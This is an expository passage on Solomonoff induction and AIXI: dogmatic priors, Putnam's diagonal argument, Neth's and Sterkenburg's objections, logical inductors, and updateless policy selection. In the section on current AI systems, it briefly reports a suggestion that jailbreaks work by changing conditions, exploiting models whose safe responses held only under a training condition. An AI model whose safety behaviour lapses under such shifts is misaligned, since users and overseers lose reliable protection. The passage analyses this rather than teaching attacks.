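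In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2006) give a bound on how fast this happens. They use the Hellinger distance, by which forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 are about 0.01 apart. If a prior gives the true source the weight w, the expected number of steps at which its forecast is at least 0.01 away from the true probability is at most 100 × ln(1/w). For w = 2^(−100), that is about 6,900 steps. If a second machine needs 50 more bits to describe the same source, the limit for its prior is about 10,400 steps. The expected number of steps at which the two predictors differ noticeably is therefore limited, however long the sequence.

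"Almost surely" allows for exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of Solomonoff priors, there are sequences on which their forecasts do not converge. Hutter and Muchnik built a universal semimeasure that fails to converge to the true source on one sequence, even though that sequence passes every computable test of randomness. They left open whether other universal semimeasures avoid such failures.

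The theorem also guarantees nothing about the first thousand symbols. After ten zeros, most people expect another zero, but Neth points out that a predictor that uses a "gruesome" machine would predict a one, because on that machine the program that prints ten zeros and then only ones is shorter than the program that prints zeros forever.

### Two agents that act

The convergence of predictors carries over to agents only for the percepts that follow the actions they take. Suppose that a left lever always gives a reward of 0.3 and a right lever always gives a reward of 1. An AIXI that always pulls left learns to predict 0.3 correctly, but it may still believe anything about the right lever.

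In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter used this gap to build the *dogmatic prior*. They start with any universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π. They add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Because π is computable, a program can approximate the probabilities of ν from below, so the mixture can include ν.

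The following version uses a tolerance of 1/128. Let the new mixture be

ξ′ = 1/2 × ν + 1/256 × ξ.

It is still universal, because every program of the old machine runs on the new one with eight extra bits at the front. At any history in which the agent has followed π, ν and ξ have given the percepts the same probability. Their relative weights are therefore still 128 to 1, or 128/129 and 1/129. The agent's two options compare as follows:

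- **Following π** is worth as much under ξ′ as under ξ, since ν and ξ agree about it.
- **Deviating** is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so at most 1/129 overall.

AIXI therefore follows π as long as π's expected reward under ξ is more than about 0.8 per cent of the highest possible reward. Experience never weakens its belief in hell, because it sees nothing that distinguishes ν from ξ while following π. In the lever world, one AIXI's prior can make it pull left forever for a reward of 0.3, while another's makes it pull right forever for a reward of 1, and each agent is exactly optimal for its own universal mixture.

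The condition on π's prospects matters because if the agent expects almost no reward from following π, even a small chance that hell does not exist makes deviating the better choice.

Two corollaries remove the condition, one by judging policies only from the start and the other by fixing the agent's lifetime. For every computable policy and every tolerance, there is a universal mixture whose AIXI has a value from the start within that tolerance of the policy's, in every environment, including uncomputable ones. Because of discounting, only finitely many histories matter for this comparison. The expected reward under ξ is positive at each of them, so the tolerance in the dogmatic prior can be set below the smallest of these values. With a fixed lifetime, every policy, computable or not, is optimal for some universal mixture.

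Leike later adapted the proof to sets of environments that do not contain their own mixture. He gives each environment a double that behaves the same way as long as the agent follows π and sends the agent to hell if it deviates. He gives the doubles much more weight than the originals.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence measure of Legg and Hutter is entirely subjective. They also examined *Pareto optimality*, a weaker standard that a policy meets if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy meets this standard in the class of all computable environments. For any two policies that act differently after some history, there is an environment that gives reward 1 forever after the first policy's action and 0 forever after the second's, so neither policy does at least as well as the other in every environment. *Optimality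 Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* likewise attributes the difficulty of proving AIXI optimal to the fact that AIXI acts, whereas a sequence predictor is passive.

### Can a learning phase restore agreement?

In the forum discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one commenter proposes giving the agent a pure learning phase, in which an operator overrides its controls and makes it try various actions so that it learns that they do not lead to hell. The commenter expects all universal priors to agree after a long enough phase.

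Whether this works depends on whether the machine or the length of the phase is fixed first. (The argument is original to this reference.) If the machine is fixed, the environment is computable, and the operator chooses actions by tossing coins, the agent's forecasts converge for every run of, say, 44 actions, because each such run has a fixed positive probability of coming up next. What the agent learns also applies to its own later choices, since environments respond to the action and not to whoever chose it. So for that machine, a long enough phase works.

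But no single phase length works for all machines. For a phase of N steps, consider an environment that behaves like ξ for N steps whatever the agent does, then sends the agent to hell after its next right pull. A mixture that gives this environment 128 times the weight of ξ is still universal, and that ratio doesn't change during the phase because both predict the same observations. An engineer who wants two AIXIs to agree after a million steps must therefore know something about their priors beforehand.

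### Putnam's sequence

Approximations have a problem that exact predictors do not, which follows from Putnam's 1963 argument. Let p be a computable predictor whose probabilities for 0 and 1 always add up to 1. Its *diagonal sequence* is the computable sequence whose next symbol is always the one to which p gives the lower probability. The predictor assigns probability at most 2^(−100) to the first 100 symbols of this sequence and probability zero to the whole infinite sequence.

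If the program can only compute p's forecasts to a requested accuracy, it may never determine which symbol has the lower probability when both probabilities are very close to 1/2. But it can always find a symbol whose probability is below 0.6, and 0.6^n also tends to zero.

p never learns to predict its diagonal sequence, however much of it p observes. M avoids this problem because no program can compute M's forecasts, so no program can print M's diagonal sequence.

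### Neth's dilemma

Neth uses Putnam's argument against a pair of replies that defenders of Solomonoff prediction often give separately. His argument has seven steps:

1. Different reference machines give different priors, and nobody has a convincing argument for one machine over the others.
2. Defenders reply that the choice does not matter in the long run, because all Solomonoff priors converge.
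3. No program can compute any of these priors. Defenders reply that people and machines can use a computable approximation.
4. A usable approximation is a computable probability measure. It has to be computable because the user needs an answer in finite time. It has to be a measure because incoherent forecasts lead an agent to accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens.
5. By Putnam's argument, every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
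6. Two approximations may have different sequences of this kind, and each may give positive probability to the other's.
7. The convergence theorem then fails. By a result of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, at least one of the approximations gives a positive probability to *polarisation*, in which shared evidence drives the disagreement between the two towards its maximum of 1.

So the defenders can give either reply but not both. Convergence requires the exact prior, which nobody can use, and if they use approximations, the arbitrary choice of a machine may affect their forecasts forever.

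The two approximations in step 6 can use different reference machines, or they can use the same machine and approximate its prior differently. A convincing argument for one natural machine would therefore not solve the problem.

One could require all acceptable approximations to give positive probability to the same events. Neth objects that they would then all rule out the same computable sequence in advance, which is a substantive assumption about the world of the kind Solomonoff's approach was meant to avoid. One could instead treat the exact prior as the agent's real opinion and the approximation as only a tool for reporting it, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold an uncomputable opinion.

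The disagreement in step 7 is not always as alarming as it sounds, because it can concern only the infinite future. For example, after 100 zeros, the estimator at the leaves of Monte Carlo AIXI's context trees gives the next zero a probability of about 0.995, 100 more zeros a probability of about 0.71, and an endless run of zeros a probability of 0. A predictor that is certain of endless zeros therefore disagrees with it maximally in Neth's sense, although their forecasts for the next symbol converge as the zeros continue. The difference would hardly matter to an agent that discounts its rewards.

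Diagonal sequences are worse, because there even the forecast for the next symbol fails. For any computable predictor p, it is easy to construct a computable rival that succeeds on p's diagonal sequence. The rival gives half its weight to p and half to the certainty that this sequence will occur. The probabilities it gives to the symbols that occur approach 1, while p's never exceed 1/2.

### A bet on the next symbol

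Neth's example is the uniform prior, which gives every string of length n the probability 2^(−n). Its diagonal sequence is all zeros if the program prints a zero in a tie. Another prior can give that sequence a positive probability, and Neth uses one that is certain of it. The version here, which is original to this reference, gives half its weight to endless zeros and half to the uniform prior, so its predictions are still defined after a one appears.

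After ten zeros, the half-and-half prior gives another zero a probability of 0.9995, while the uniform prior still gives it 1/2. Their disagreement about the whole future has reached 0.999.

Suppose two agents watch the same sequence and choose before each symbol whether to bet that it will be 0. Declining earns a reward of 0.6. Betting earns a reward of 1 if the symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise. An agent should bet if it assigns a probability above 0.6 to a 0.

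| Sequence | Agent with the uniform prior | Agent with the half-and-half prior |
|---|---|---|
| 000000… | always declines, earns 0.6 per step | always bets, earns 1 per step |
| fair coin tosses | always declines, earns 0.6 per step | bets until the first 1, then always declines |
| 100000… | always declines, earns 0.6 per step | loses once, then always declines |

On the first sequence, the agents act differently at every step. Both see the same data whatever they do, so neither lacks the chance to explore. The agent with the uniform prior cannot learn from the data because, under that prior, past symbols carry no information about the next.

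The half-and-half prior looks like the better approximation of Solomonoff's. On coin tosses, an agent using it makes only two losing bets on average, with an expected loss of 0.1 each. But the third row is the half-and-half prior's own diagonal sequence, if the program again prints a zero in a tie. After the single 1, the prior predicts coin tosses forever, so the agent turns down a bet that would win every time. A third prior could add this sequence to its list, but it would also have a diagonal sequence.

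### When to stop computing

Sterkenburg reaches a similar conclusion by asking how anyone would use a limit-computable predictor. Its estimates converge, but a forecaster has to announce a number before the next symbol arrives, and so needs a rule for when to stop and announce the current estimate. If the rule is computable, the estimating program and the rule together form a computable predictor, which by Putnam's argument cannot be universal. If the rule is not computable, the forecaster cannot follow it, and so cannot obtain the ideal forecast even though the estimates converge to it.

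For example, a predictor might run its search for 2^t stages before predicting symbol t. A program that prints this predictor's diagonal sequence has to run the predictor at every step, so it takes slightly longer than the predictor does. The predictor therefore never has enough time to run that program within its own search, which also has to run many others.

A second predictor that uses the same machine but searches for long enough will find this program. Suppose the program has 200 bits. Once the second predictor has time to run it, the true continuation always has an estimated probability of at least 2^(−200). The probabilities of the false continuations, added up over all steps, cannot exceed 1, because no sequence can begin with two of them. These probabilities must therefore shrink to zero, so the second predictor's forecasts of the true continuation approach 1, while the first predictor's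 stay at or below 1/2. The two predictors disagree forever on this sequence, although they differ only in their cut-off rules.

The number of stages has to grow over time, because a stage-k policy with a fixed k has no estimates for long histories.

Sterkenburg argues that if we give up computability and keep only the claim that M learns every computable source, a mixture of all computable measures would do just as well. The mixture is a probability measure, so it has no missing probability to explain, and it rests on the more natural assumption that a computable measure generates the data.

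### The ideal as a gold standard

Ray Solomonoff thought his prior was useful despite being uncomputable. He wrote in 1997 that it "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems." Leike and Hutter allow AIXI the same role, even after showing how much it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. On this view, approximations only have to do well compared with the standard and don't have to be universal themselves.

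Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) develop this reply in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They first give the reference machine an extra tape on which it can look up all the information available to the observer, such as a snapshot of the web and the code of every programming language in use. They call this information the observer's *information vantage point*. The prior then favours programs that are short for someone who has this information. If the observer has access to a more suitable machine, the tape already holds an interpreter for it, so using that machine adds only the bits needed to point to the interpreter to a program's length.

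Their main theorem bounds the *regret* of this prior against any rival, which is its extra logarithmic loss compared with the rival. Up to a constant, the regret is at most the information that the rival's code contains about the data beyond what is already on the tape. A rival with next year's stock prices built in can therefore have much lower loss, but one produced by ordinary means almost certainly can't, because Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program, even a randomised one, cannot be expected to create much information about the data.

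The same bound covers approximating programs that stop at some time. If the stopping time takes k bits to specify, it can add only about k bits to the regret. A program that keeps improving its estimates can therefore beat the ideal by k extra bits only after running for roughly as long as the longest-running k-bit program that eventually stops. These times grow faster than any computable function of k. When machines are measured by their number of states instead of bits, the longest run that eventually stops is 47,176,870 steps for five states, and one six-state machine is known to run for more steps than ordinary notation can express before stopping.

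The ideal is a sound upper limit on what practical predictors can achieve, but it doesn't establish how close they come to it or to one another.

### Where approximations do agree

Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs in parallel and gives each n-bit program a 2^(−n) share of the computing time. It can compete with every predictor that is both short and fast. If a 30-bit program needs 1,000 steps per symbol, the approximation needs about a trillion steps per symbol to keep up.

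This limits disagreement. Suppose two approximations are both Bayesian mixtures, a 30-bit program prints the actual sequence, and both approximations run that program in time and give it a weight of at least 2^(−30). By the general bound for mixtures, each has a total loss of at most 30 bits over the whole infinite sequence. A forecast that gives the actual symbol a probability of 0.6 or less adds at least 0.73 bits of loss, so each approximation can make at most 41 such forecasts. If the sequence is all zeros from some point on, agents using the two approximations in the betting game will take different actions at no more than 82 steps after that point.

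This guarantee does not cover diagonal sequences, because the program that prints one runs for longer than the approximation allows. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that every computable predictor can have infinite regret against another that takes about the same time and confidently predicts the opposite. Adding that other predictor to the mixture produces a new mixture, which can have infinite regret against yet another predictor. They do not analyse the trade-off between computing time and data any further.

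How much this matters depends on who produces the data. The diagonal sequence of the ideal predictor M is uncomputable, and Ebtekar and colleagues remark that it does not look like one that would arise naturally. The diagonal sequence of a practical approximation is much easier to produce, and in matching pennies, an opponent with the agent's code and slightly more computing time will produce it on purpose.

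Another limitation of the regret theorem that matters for agents is that it holds for logarithmic loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving probabilities near 1/2. If the predictor must instead make a definite guess and is penalized for each mistake, M is wrong on every symbol of the uncomputable sequence built against it. Over 1,000 symbols, M makes 1,000 mistakes, while the better of "always 0" and "always 1" makes at most 500. Both are trivial programs that contain almost no information about the data, so the bound fails. Ebtekar and colleagues speculate that a version for other kinds of loss would have to count the information the data contain about the halting problem.

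Even the exact ideal can give different forecasts depending on how it is used. Ebtekar and colleagues compare two ways of predicting after a long run of zeros. A *lifelong learner* treats the zeros as the beginning of the sequence it has to predict, and its probability for a 1 tends to zero as the run gets longer. A *freshly restarted* learner puts the zeros on the tape of background information and predicts the next symbol as the start of a new sequence. Its probability for a 1 never falls below some positive number, because it has to compete with predictors that are scored only on the new sequence. If that number is 0.001 and declining the bet pays 0.9995, the lifelong learner eventually bets on another zero and the restarted learner never does.

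### Do current AI systems approximate the ideal?

Ebtekar and colleagues think modern AI systems roughly approximate universal induction, though they call the evidence preliminary. Part of that evidence is a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that a wide neural network with randomly chosen parameters is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. Random choice among networks that fit the training data therefore favours those that behave like small ones. Small networks resemble short programs because they can encode small logical circuits, but Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the preference extends to all short programs and whether it persists under practical training methods.

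Chris Mingard and colleagues found something similar in 2025 for fully connected networks that learn functions from bits to a single bit. The probability that random parameters produce a given function falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's description under a standard compression algorithm. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but objects to treating this compression algorithm as a stand-in for "the" universal prior. Every predictor favours what is simple under *some* way of describing data. We still need to explain why this particular preference suits real data, and Solomonoff's theory does not help with that.

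In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate Solomonoff's prior, using the output of random programs with a time limit. The network also did well on inputs it had not seen. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data alone cannot account for this, because data never determine what a network does with unseen inputs. The network's architecture and training method must also favor some predictions over others.

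This limits how much we can expect two systems that fit the same data to agree. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example from AI safety. If some condition always holds in training, a system that has learned to respond safely will behave there exactly like one that has learned to respond safely only under that condition. The two can differ once people use them and the condition no longer holds. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by introducing such a change of conditions.

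### Is coming closer always an improvement?

Neth grants, for the sake of argument, that an unreachable ideal may still be worth approximating, and refers to the philosophers Julia Staffel and Jennifer Carr for the debate on this. Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) sets out a theory of degrees of rationality, in which thinkers who fall short of the ideal can still be more or less rational. Carr defends *ideal epistemology*, the study of norms that no limited thinker could fully satisfy. Sterkenburg compares the gold standard to Carr's project because in both cases an unreachable norm is supposed to guide those who can only approximate it.

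Coming closer to coherence helps even if someone never reaches it, because a bookmaker can take less from them. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns one dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a bet that returns one dollar if it doesn't. They pay $1.20 for the pair and get back exactly one dollar, so they lose 20 cents. If they value each bet at 51 cents, they lose only 2 cents.

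Universality is all or nothing, and no computable predictor has it, because each one gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Sterkenburg's main objection to treating Solomonoff's prior as the gold standard is that its one distinctive virtue, universality, disappears in every approximation anyone could use. He adds that the advice to approximate the prior is nearly empty, because for any computable predictor, one can choose a reference machine and limits on length and time that make that predictor the approximation. The dogmatic prior has a similar consequence for agents, since it can make AIXI follow nearly any computable policy.

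The reply of Ebtekar and colleagues works best if one values the ideal for something that comes in degrees. With more time, an approximation can compete with longer and slower programs, and each added program improves prediction on the sequences it predicts. This is a reason to prefer more computation on a given machine, but not to prefer one machine over another, except that the machine should have access to everything the user knows. Sterkenburg recommends studying instead which assumptions a learning method builds in and for which data they are appropriate.

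For agents, the measure of closeness also matters. In the ten-step vault example, the best policy pulls the lever twice at the start and collects 8, while a policy that always rests collects 1. A policy that pulls once and then rests matches the best policy's first action but collects only 0.9, because the first pull only helps if the second follows. Copying more of the ideal agent's actions can therefore make an agent worse off. Measuring closeness by value avoids this problem, since a policy within 0.01 of the best value loses at most 0.01. But no single program can produce such a policy for every tolerance.

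## Can an agent bind itself to a policy it has not computed?

An agent that cannot compute the optimal policy can still vow to follow it. How much the vow settles depends on what the agent means by "the optimal policy". It could mean any of these:

- the *ideal*, which is whatever policy fits a description such as "has the highest value under ξ at every history"
- the *limit*, which is the policy that a particular program converges on, such as the program for the ε-optimal agent
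- the *running agent*, which is that program together with its cut-off rule, so that the agent takes whichever action the program prefers when the computing stops
- the *table*, which is the list of actions that the program has worked out so far.

Anyone who wants to rely on such a commitment needs to know whether it picks out one action at every history, whether the agent can find that action in time, whether another party can predict or check the action, and whether the agent has reason to keep the commitment once further computation favours a different action.

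| Vow to follow | One action at every history? | Found in time? | Open to checking? | Reason to keep to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal | Only with a machine, a discount, a definition of value and a rule for ties | Not in general | Not in general | Yes, because more computing changes only the agent's opinion of what the ideal requires |
| The limit | Yes, if the program's choices settle | The program gets there but gives no signal | Only provisionally | Yes, for the same reason |
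| The running agent | Yes, if the cut-off counts computing steps | Yes | Yes, by running the program again | Only if others respond to the policy itself |
| The table | Only as far as it reaches, unless it has a default | Yes | Yes, by looking it up | Only if others respond to the policy itself |

### What the vow has to name

An agent that commits to "the highest value at every history" must also specify its reference machine, because the policy depends on that choice. Under one reference machine, AIXI may pull a lever that gives a reward of 0.3 forever, while under another it may pull a lever that gives a reward of 1 forever.

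It must also specify its discount factor γ. Suppose the vault from the AIXItl example stays open forever once the agent pulls the lever twice, and the agent lives forever. Resting forever is worth 0.1, and opening the vault is worth γ². With γ = 0.9, opening the vault is worth 0.81, so the agent should open it. With γ = 0.3, it is worth 0.09, so the agent should rest.

The definition of value also determines whether the agent prefers a reward of 1 just before the world ends or a reward of 0.01 in a world that goes on.

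Finally, the agent needs a rule for choosing between tied actions. Without one, any of them satisfies its commitment, which doesn't hurt the agent but makes it harder to predict. A fixed order of preference would single out exactly one policy, but no known program converges on that policy.

A vow to follow some ε-optimal policy determines less of what the agent will do, because with a tolerance of 0.1, two actions worth 0.80 and 0.77 can both be acceptable. A vow to follow the limit of one particular program avoids this, because the program's text fixes the grid of candidate values, the order in which it runs other programs and the order of preference. The designer only has to ensure that the program's choices eventually stop changing.

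An agent that commits to running an algorithm has to limit the computation by steps, not by seconds as Monte Carlo AIXI does, and has to include any random seed in the commitment. AIXItl already meets both requirements. An agent that commits to a finite table of actions also needs a default, such as always pulling the left lever, for histories the table doesn't list. That default covers all but finitely many histories.

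### Deadlines and inspectors

No program computes the ideal agent's action at every history. A program that computes a policy in the limit eventually settles on its final action, but even an agent that knows the maximum number of revisions cannot tell when the last one will come. If the agent has to act by a deadline, it may break its commitment to that policy without knowing it.

An inspector has the same difficulty. In the earlier search example, suppose the agent takes the safe action after 500,000 stages. An inspector with a faster computer reaches stage 1,000,000 and finds that the program's output has changed to the search action. If the agent committed to following the limit, the inspector cannot yet show that it broke its commitment, because in general the output may change again. But if the agent committed to following the program with a cut-off at stage 500,000, the inspector can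 run exactly that many stages and confirm that the agent complied, even though it chose the worse action.

This check takes as much computing as the agent used. A predictor also needs to know the history. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (Chris_Leong, 2018) points out that someone who knows an agent's source code perfectly is still unlikely to know its exact observations, because of random noise. In a reply, jessicata says that an agent should commit to a policy early in its reasoning if doing so benefits it, so that even predictors with little computing power will know what it will do. An agent that runs 2^t stages at step t is hard for such predictors to follow. A predictor that can run a million stages keeps up only through step 19.

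### Adopting a prior that nobody can compute

An agent might answer that it is already bound to the ideal, because Solomonoff's prior is its real opinion and it only uses its program to report that opinion. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold such an opinion, but grants that this would avoid his dilemma if it were possible. Whether it is possible depends on what determines which prior an agent has, a question he leaves open.

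Representing the prior seems the easier part, since the definition of M fits on one line, which an agent can store and reason about. It is harder to say what ties the agent's behaviour to M rather than to some computable prior that has given the same forecasts so far. One answer is how the agent would revise its forecasts if it had more time. Two agents may give the same forecast after a second of computing, although only one of them would go on revising it towards M.

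This answer assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2^n states, so a program computing one forecast on it must eventually stop or repeat itself, and another program could work out the outcome. The program converges on M only if its memory is unlimited. We idealise in a similar way when we say that a pocket calculator adds, although it fails on numbers with too many digits. But a calculator with enough memory would give the right sum and stop, whereas no amount of memory would let the predictor recognise its final forecast.

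The agent could also give up the ideal. Neth notes that his argument creates no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who think a prior expresses the agent's own assumptions. On their view, the forecasts the agent actually computes can be its opinion. The agent then has a prior it can act on, which includes the assumption that the agent's own diagonal sequence will not occur.

### Computing as a kind of learning

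If calculation uses no resources, an agent can have a reason to keep to a policy that its later calculations reject only in a world that responds to the policy itself, not just to the agent's actions.

The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. In the version in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Omega asks you for $10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100 only if you would have paid on heads. Once you know that the coin landed heads, paying just loses you $10. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × 10 = $45. An updateless agent chooses by the value before the toss, so it pays.

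Now suppose a distant digit of π replaces the coin, with even digits counting as heads. The agent can learn the digit by computing for long enough, without any new percept.

An updateless choice here requires uncertainty about the result of a calculation, but Solomonoff's prior spreads its weight over environments the agent might be in. Suppose the agent has already seen many digits of π. A short program prints every digit of π, including the one in question. A program that prints π up to that digit and then departs from it must also specify the position, which can take 40 bits for a position below a trillion. The world in which the digit came out differently therefore has about 2^(−40) times the weight of the real one. Omega's $100 in that world adds less than a billionth of a dollar to the value of paying, so the best policy under the prior is to refuse, even though nobody has computed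 the digit yet.

It does not help to split the agent into a part that proves theorems and a part that decides in advance how to react to them. If the second part uses a universal prior to rate the possible reactions, its ratings already reflect the digit.

In its early stages, an approximating program lacks the digit, but it does not represent this as a probability. In the search example, its estimates before program n stops are the same as they would be if program n ran forever.

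### Prices for unproved sentences

A *logical inductor* is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it computes. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* (2016) does this for conjectures and for claims about the results of long computations and its own probabilities.

Ordinary probability theory does not let an agent be uncertain about a mathematical fact just because it has not computed it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

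Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as market prices. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for each of a finite number of sentences, and a theorem prover adds to the list of proved sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits against its prices while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed.

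Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 0.20 for ever more distant digits. If a tenth of them are 7s, a trader who sells one share in each claim earns 20 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average. To avoid endless losses, the reasoner has to move its price toward 0.10. The price of every sentence must also converge, since a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high forever.

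Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists and that its prices converge to a coherent probability distribution. This distribution gives every finite string at least a fixed fraction of its probability under M, so by Putnam's argument no program can compute it. Like the program for M, a logical inductor therefore converges without any signal that it is close to the limit. Unlike that program, it assigns explicit odds at each early stage to what it has not yet computed.

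### An early choice and a late one

Suppose that an agent's logical inductor gives probability 1/2 to the distant digit of π being even on day 20, and has computed the digit by day 1,000. Before Omega announces anything, but after day 1,000, a bookmaker offers the agent $4 for naming correctly whether the digit is odd or even. The agent considers three policies:

| Policy | Total if even | Total if odd | Expected on day 20 |
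|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "odd", and pay Omega if asked | −$10 | $104 | $47 |
| Compute the digit, name it correctly, and refuse Omega | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Compute the digit, name it correctly, and pay Omega if asked | −$6 | $104 | $49 |

On day 20, the best policy is to use the digit for the bet but still pay Omega. If the digit is even, only the first column of totals still counts on day 1,000, and refusing to pay is better by $10.

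An agent that writes a table of actions on day 20 cannot include the right answer to the bookmaker, because it does not know the answer yet. It can instead choose a program that will find the answer later but ignore it when Omega asks for money.

abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a general method of this kind. (The author is Abram Demski, who also wrote *Understanding Trust* with Hsia and Rapoport.) For a problem that allows n days of thinking, the agent does the following:

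1. It runs a logical inductor up to an early day f(n), for example log n.
2. It uses the prices on that day to rate a set of policies. Each one is a program that takes the inductor's *later* prices as input and gives an action.
3. It picks the policy with the highest rating, or now and then a random one, so that it can learn what the others would do.
4. It runs the inductor up to day n and feeds the prices to the chosen policy.

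The set of policies may grow with n, but only slowly. If the agent compared many policies while its ratings were still inaccurate, it would usually choose one it had overrated.

Demski argues that this method converges to paying Omega if the digit is too hard to compute by day f(n). It also handles a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which an opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and a transparent box always contains $1,000. Suppose the predictor can compute for 1,000 days and the agent for 1,000,000. By the end, the agent can work out what the predictor has done, and taking both boxes then always earns $1,000 more. But if the agent chooses its policy on day 20, the predictor can repeat those 20 days of reasoning, so the agent earns $1,000,000 if it chooses to take one box and $1,000 if it chooses to take both.

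### How early is too early?

The method does not specify f. If the digit takes 50 days to compute, an agent that chooses on day 20 pays Omega and an agent that chooses on day 100 refuses. With a slower-growing f, the agent pays in more such cases, but it chooses using earlier, less sensible beliefs. abramdemski acknowledges this trade-off and calls the method "just a dirty trick" that offers no insight into how to choose f.

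He is more critical in a later post, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (UDT stands for updateless decision theory). Thinking for longer is itself a kind of updating, and the theory of logical induction guarantees almost nothing about early beliefs. Demski and colleagues call judgements made that early basically arbitrary.

At an early stage, the agent could avoid a hasty choice by adopting the policy of deciding later, but it must then know how poor its early beliefs are. In the search example, the safe action is worth 0.46, and the search action is worth 0.86 if program n stops. Suppose the agent could run the program for another million steps before choosing, which reduces its payoff by 0.01. If it gives the program a probability of 1/2 of stopping in that time, waiting is worth 1/2 × 0.86 + 1/2 × 0.46 − 0.01 = 0.65, so it waits. If its early probability is instead 0.001,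 waiting seems to be worth only 0.4504, so it binds itself to the safe action. If the program does stop in that time, the agent gets 0.39 less than it would have by waiting.

In the comments on the 2017 post, Richard Ngo asks whether a still earlier stage could choose how to use the early one. Martín Soto replies that additional levels protect better against learning too much, but also lead to more silly decisions by the very early stage. He thinks that no general solution exists, because one would have to know in advance which information is worth having. Demski hopes to match human intuitions about what to ignore. He warns that an agent that ignores too much may give control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate.

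Other agents can make early binding dangerous. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both. A driver who commits early to going straight wins against one who waits and responds. But if both drivers reason this way, each tries to commit before learning anything about the other, and they crash. Demski describes this as "a race to make the most uninformed decision."

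Demski also thinks that policy selection fails at the *Troll Bridge* problem, no matter how slowly f grows. Not crossing a bridge is worth 5 and crossing is worth 10, but a troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent crosses at random in order to explore. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only when exploring, and crossing would then lead to 0. So the agent can prove that if this claim has a proof, the claim is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the claim itself, and it stops crossing except at random. He had not checked this argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubts in the comments that it works.

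An agent can decide what to ignore by asking how the other party reasons. Demski and colleagues modify counterfactual mugging so that the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should pay as long as the probability of heads is below 10/11. After eight heads in a row that probability is 9/10, so it should pay. After ten it is 11/12, so it should refuse. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should pay whatever tosses it saw. The agent should therefore take the practice tosses into account exactly when Omega does. Demski and colleagues want the same for calculations but have not found a way to achieve it.

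### Keeping the standard and revising the policy

In another proposal, the agent commits only to a standard for comparing policies, such as their value from the start under its prior. It keeps searching and always acts on the best policy it has found so far.

If the agent has already acted, it must compare only policies that agree with its past actions. Suppose the agent in the ten-step vault has rested twice before it discovers the policy that pulls the lever at steps 1 and 2. That policy is worth 8 from the start, but its score does not depend on what it prescribes after two rests, because it never reaches such a history. If it prescribes resting from then on, an agent that follows it collects 1 in total. The best policy that begins with two rests pulls at steps 3 and 4 and collects 6.2.

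With this restriction, the agent still pays Omega if a real coin decides, because the prior still gives weight to the world in which the coin landed tails. If a digit of π decides instead, and more computing improves the agent's estimate of each policy's score, the agent will eventually treat the digit as settled and refuse to pay. To keep paying, it would have to fix its early probabilities as part of the standard, which again raises the question of how early they should be.

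One can also accept this result and let the agent update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, which would make commitment races much less of a problem. It loses money if Omega uses digits of π, but such cases may be rare. Under this rule, a vow to the ideal makes sense as a commitment to keep the prior and the definition of value fixed, while any calculation may change the agent's opinion of what they require.

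In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski finds it worthwhile to be updateless about observations but doubts that it is worthwhile for logic, and he is uncomfortable with treating the two so differently. To see why, suppose two agents learn the same digit of π, one by computing it in its own processor and the other by reading it from a calculator's screen. The first has made a computation, so it refuses to pay Omega. The second has made an observation, so if it cannot repeat the calculation itself, it has to go on treating the digit as unknown, and it pays.

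Another objection is that an agent that updates on every calculation can lose to rivals that do not. It could try to compensate by binding itself in particular cases, but it would have to do so before thinking much about them.

### Trusting a choice not yet made

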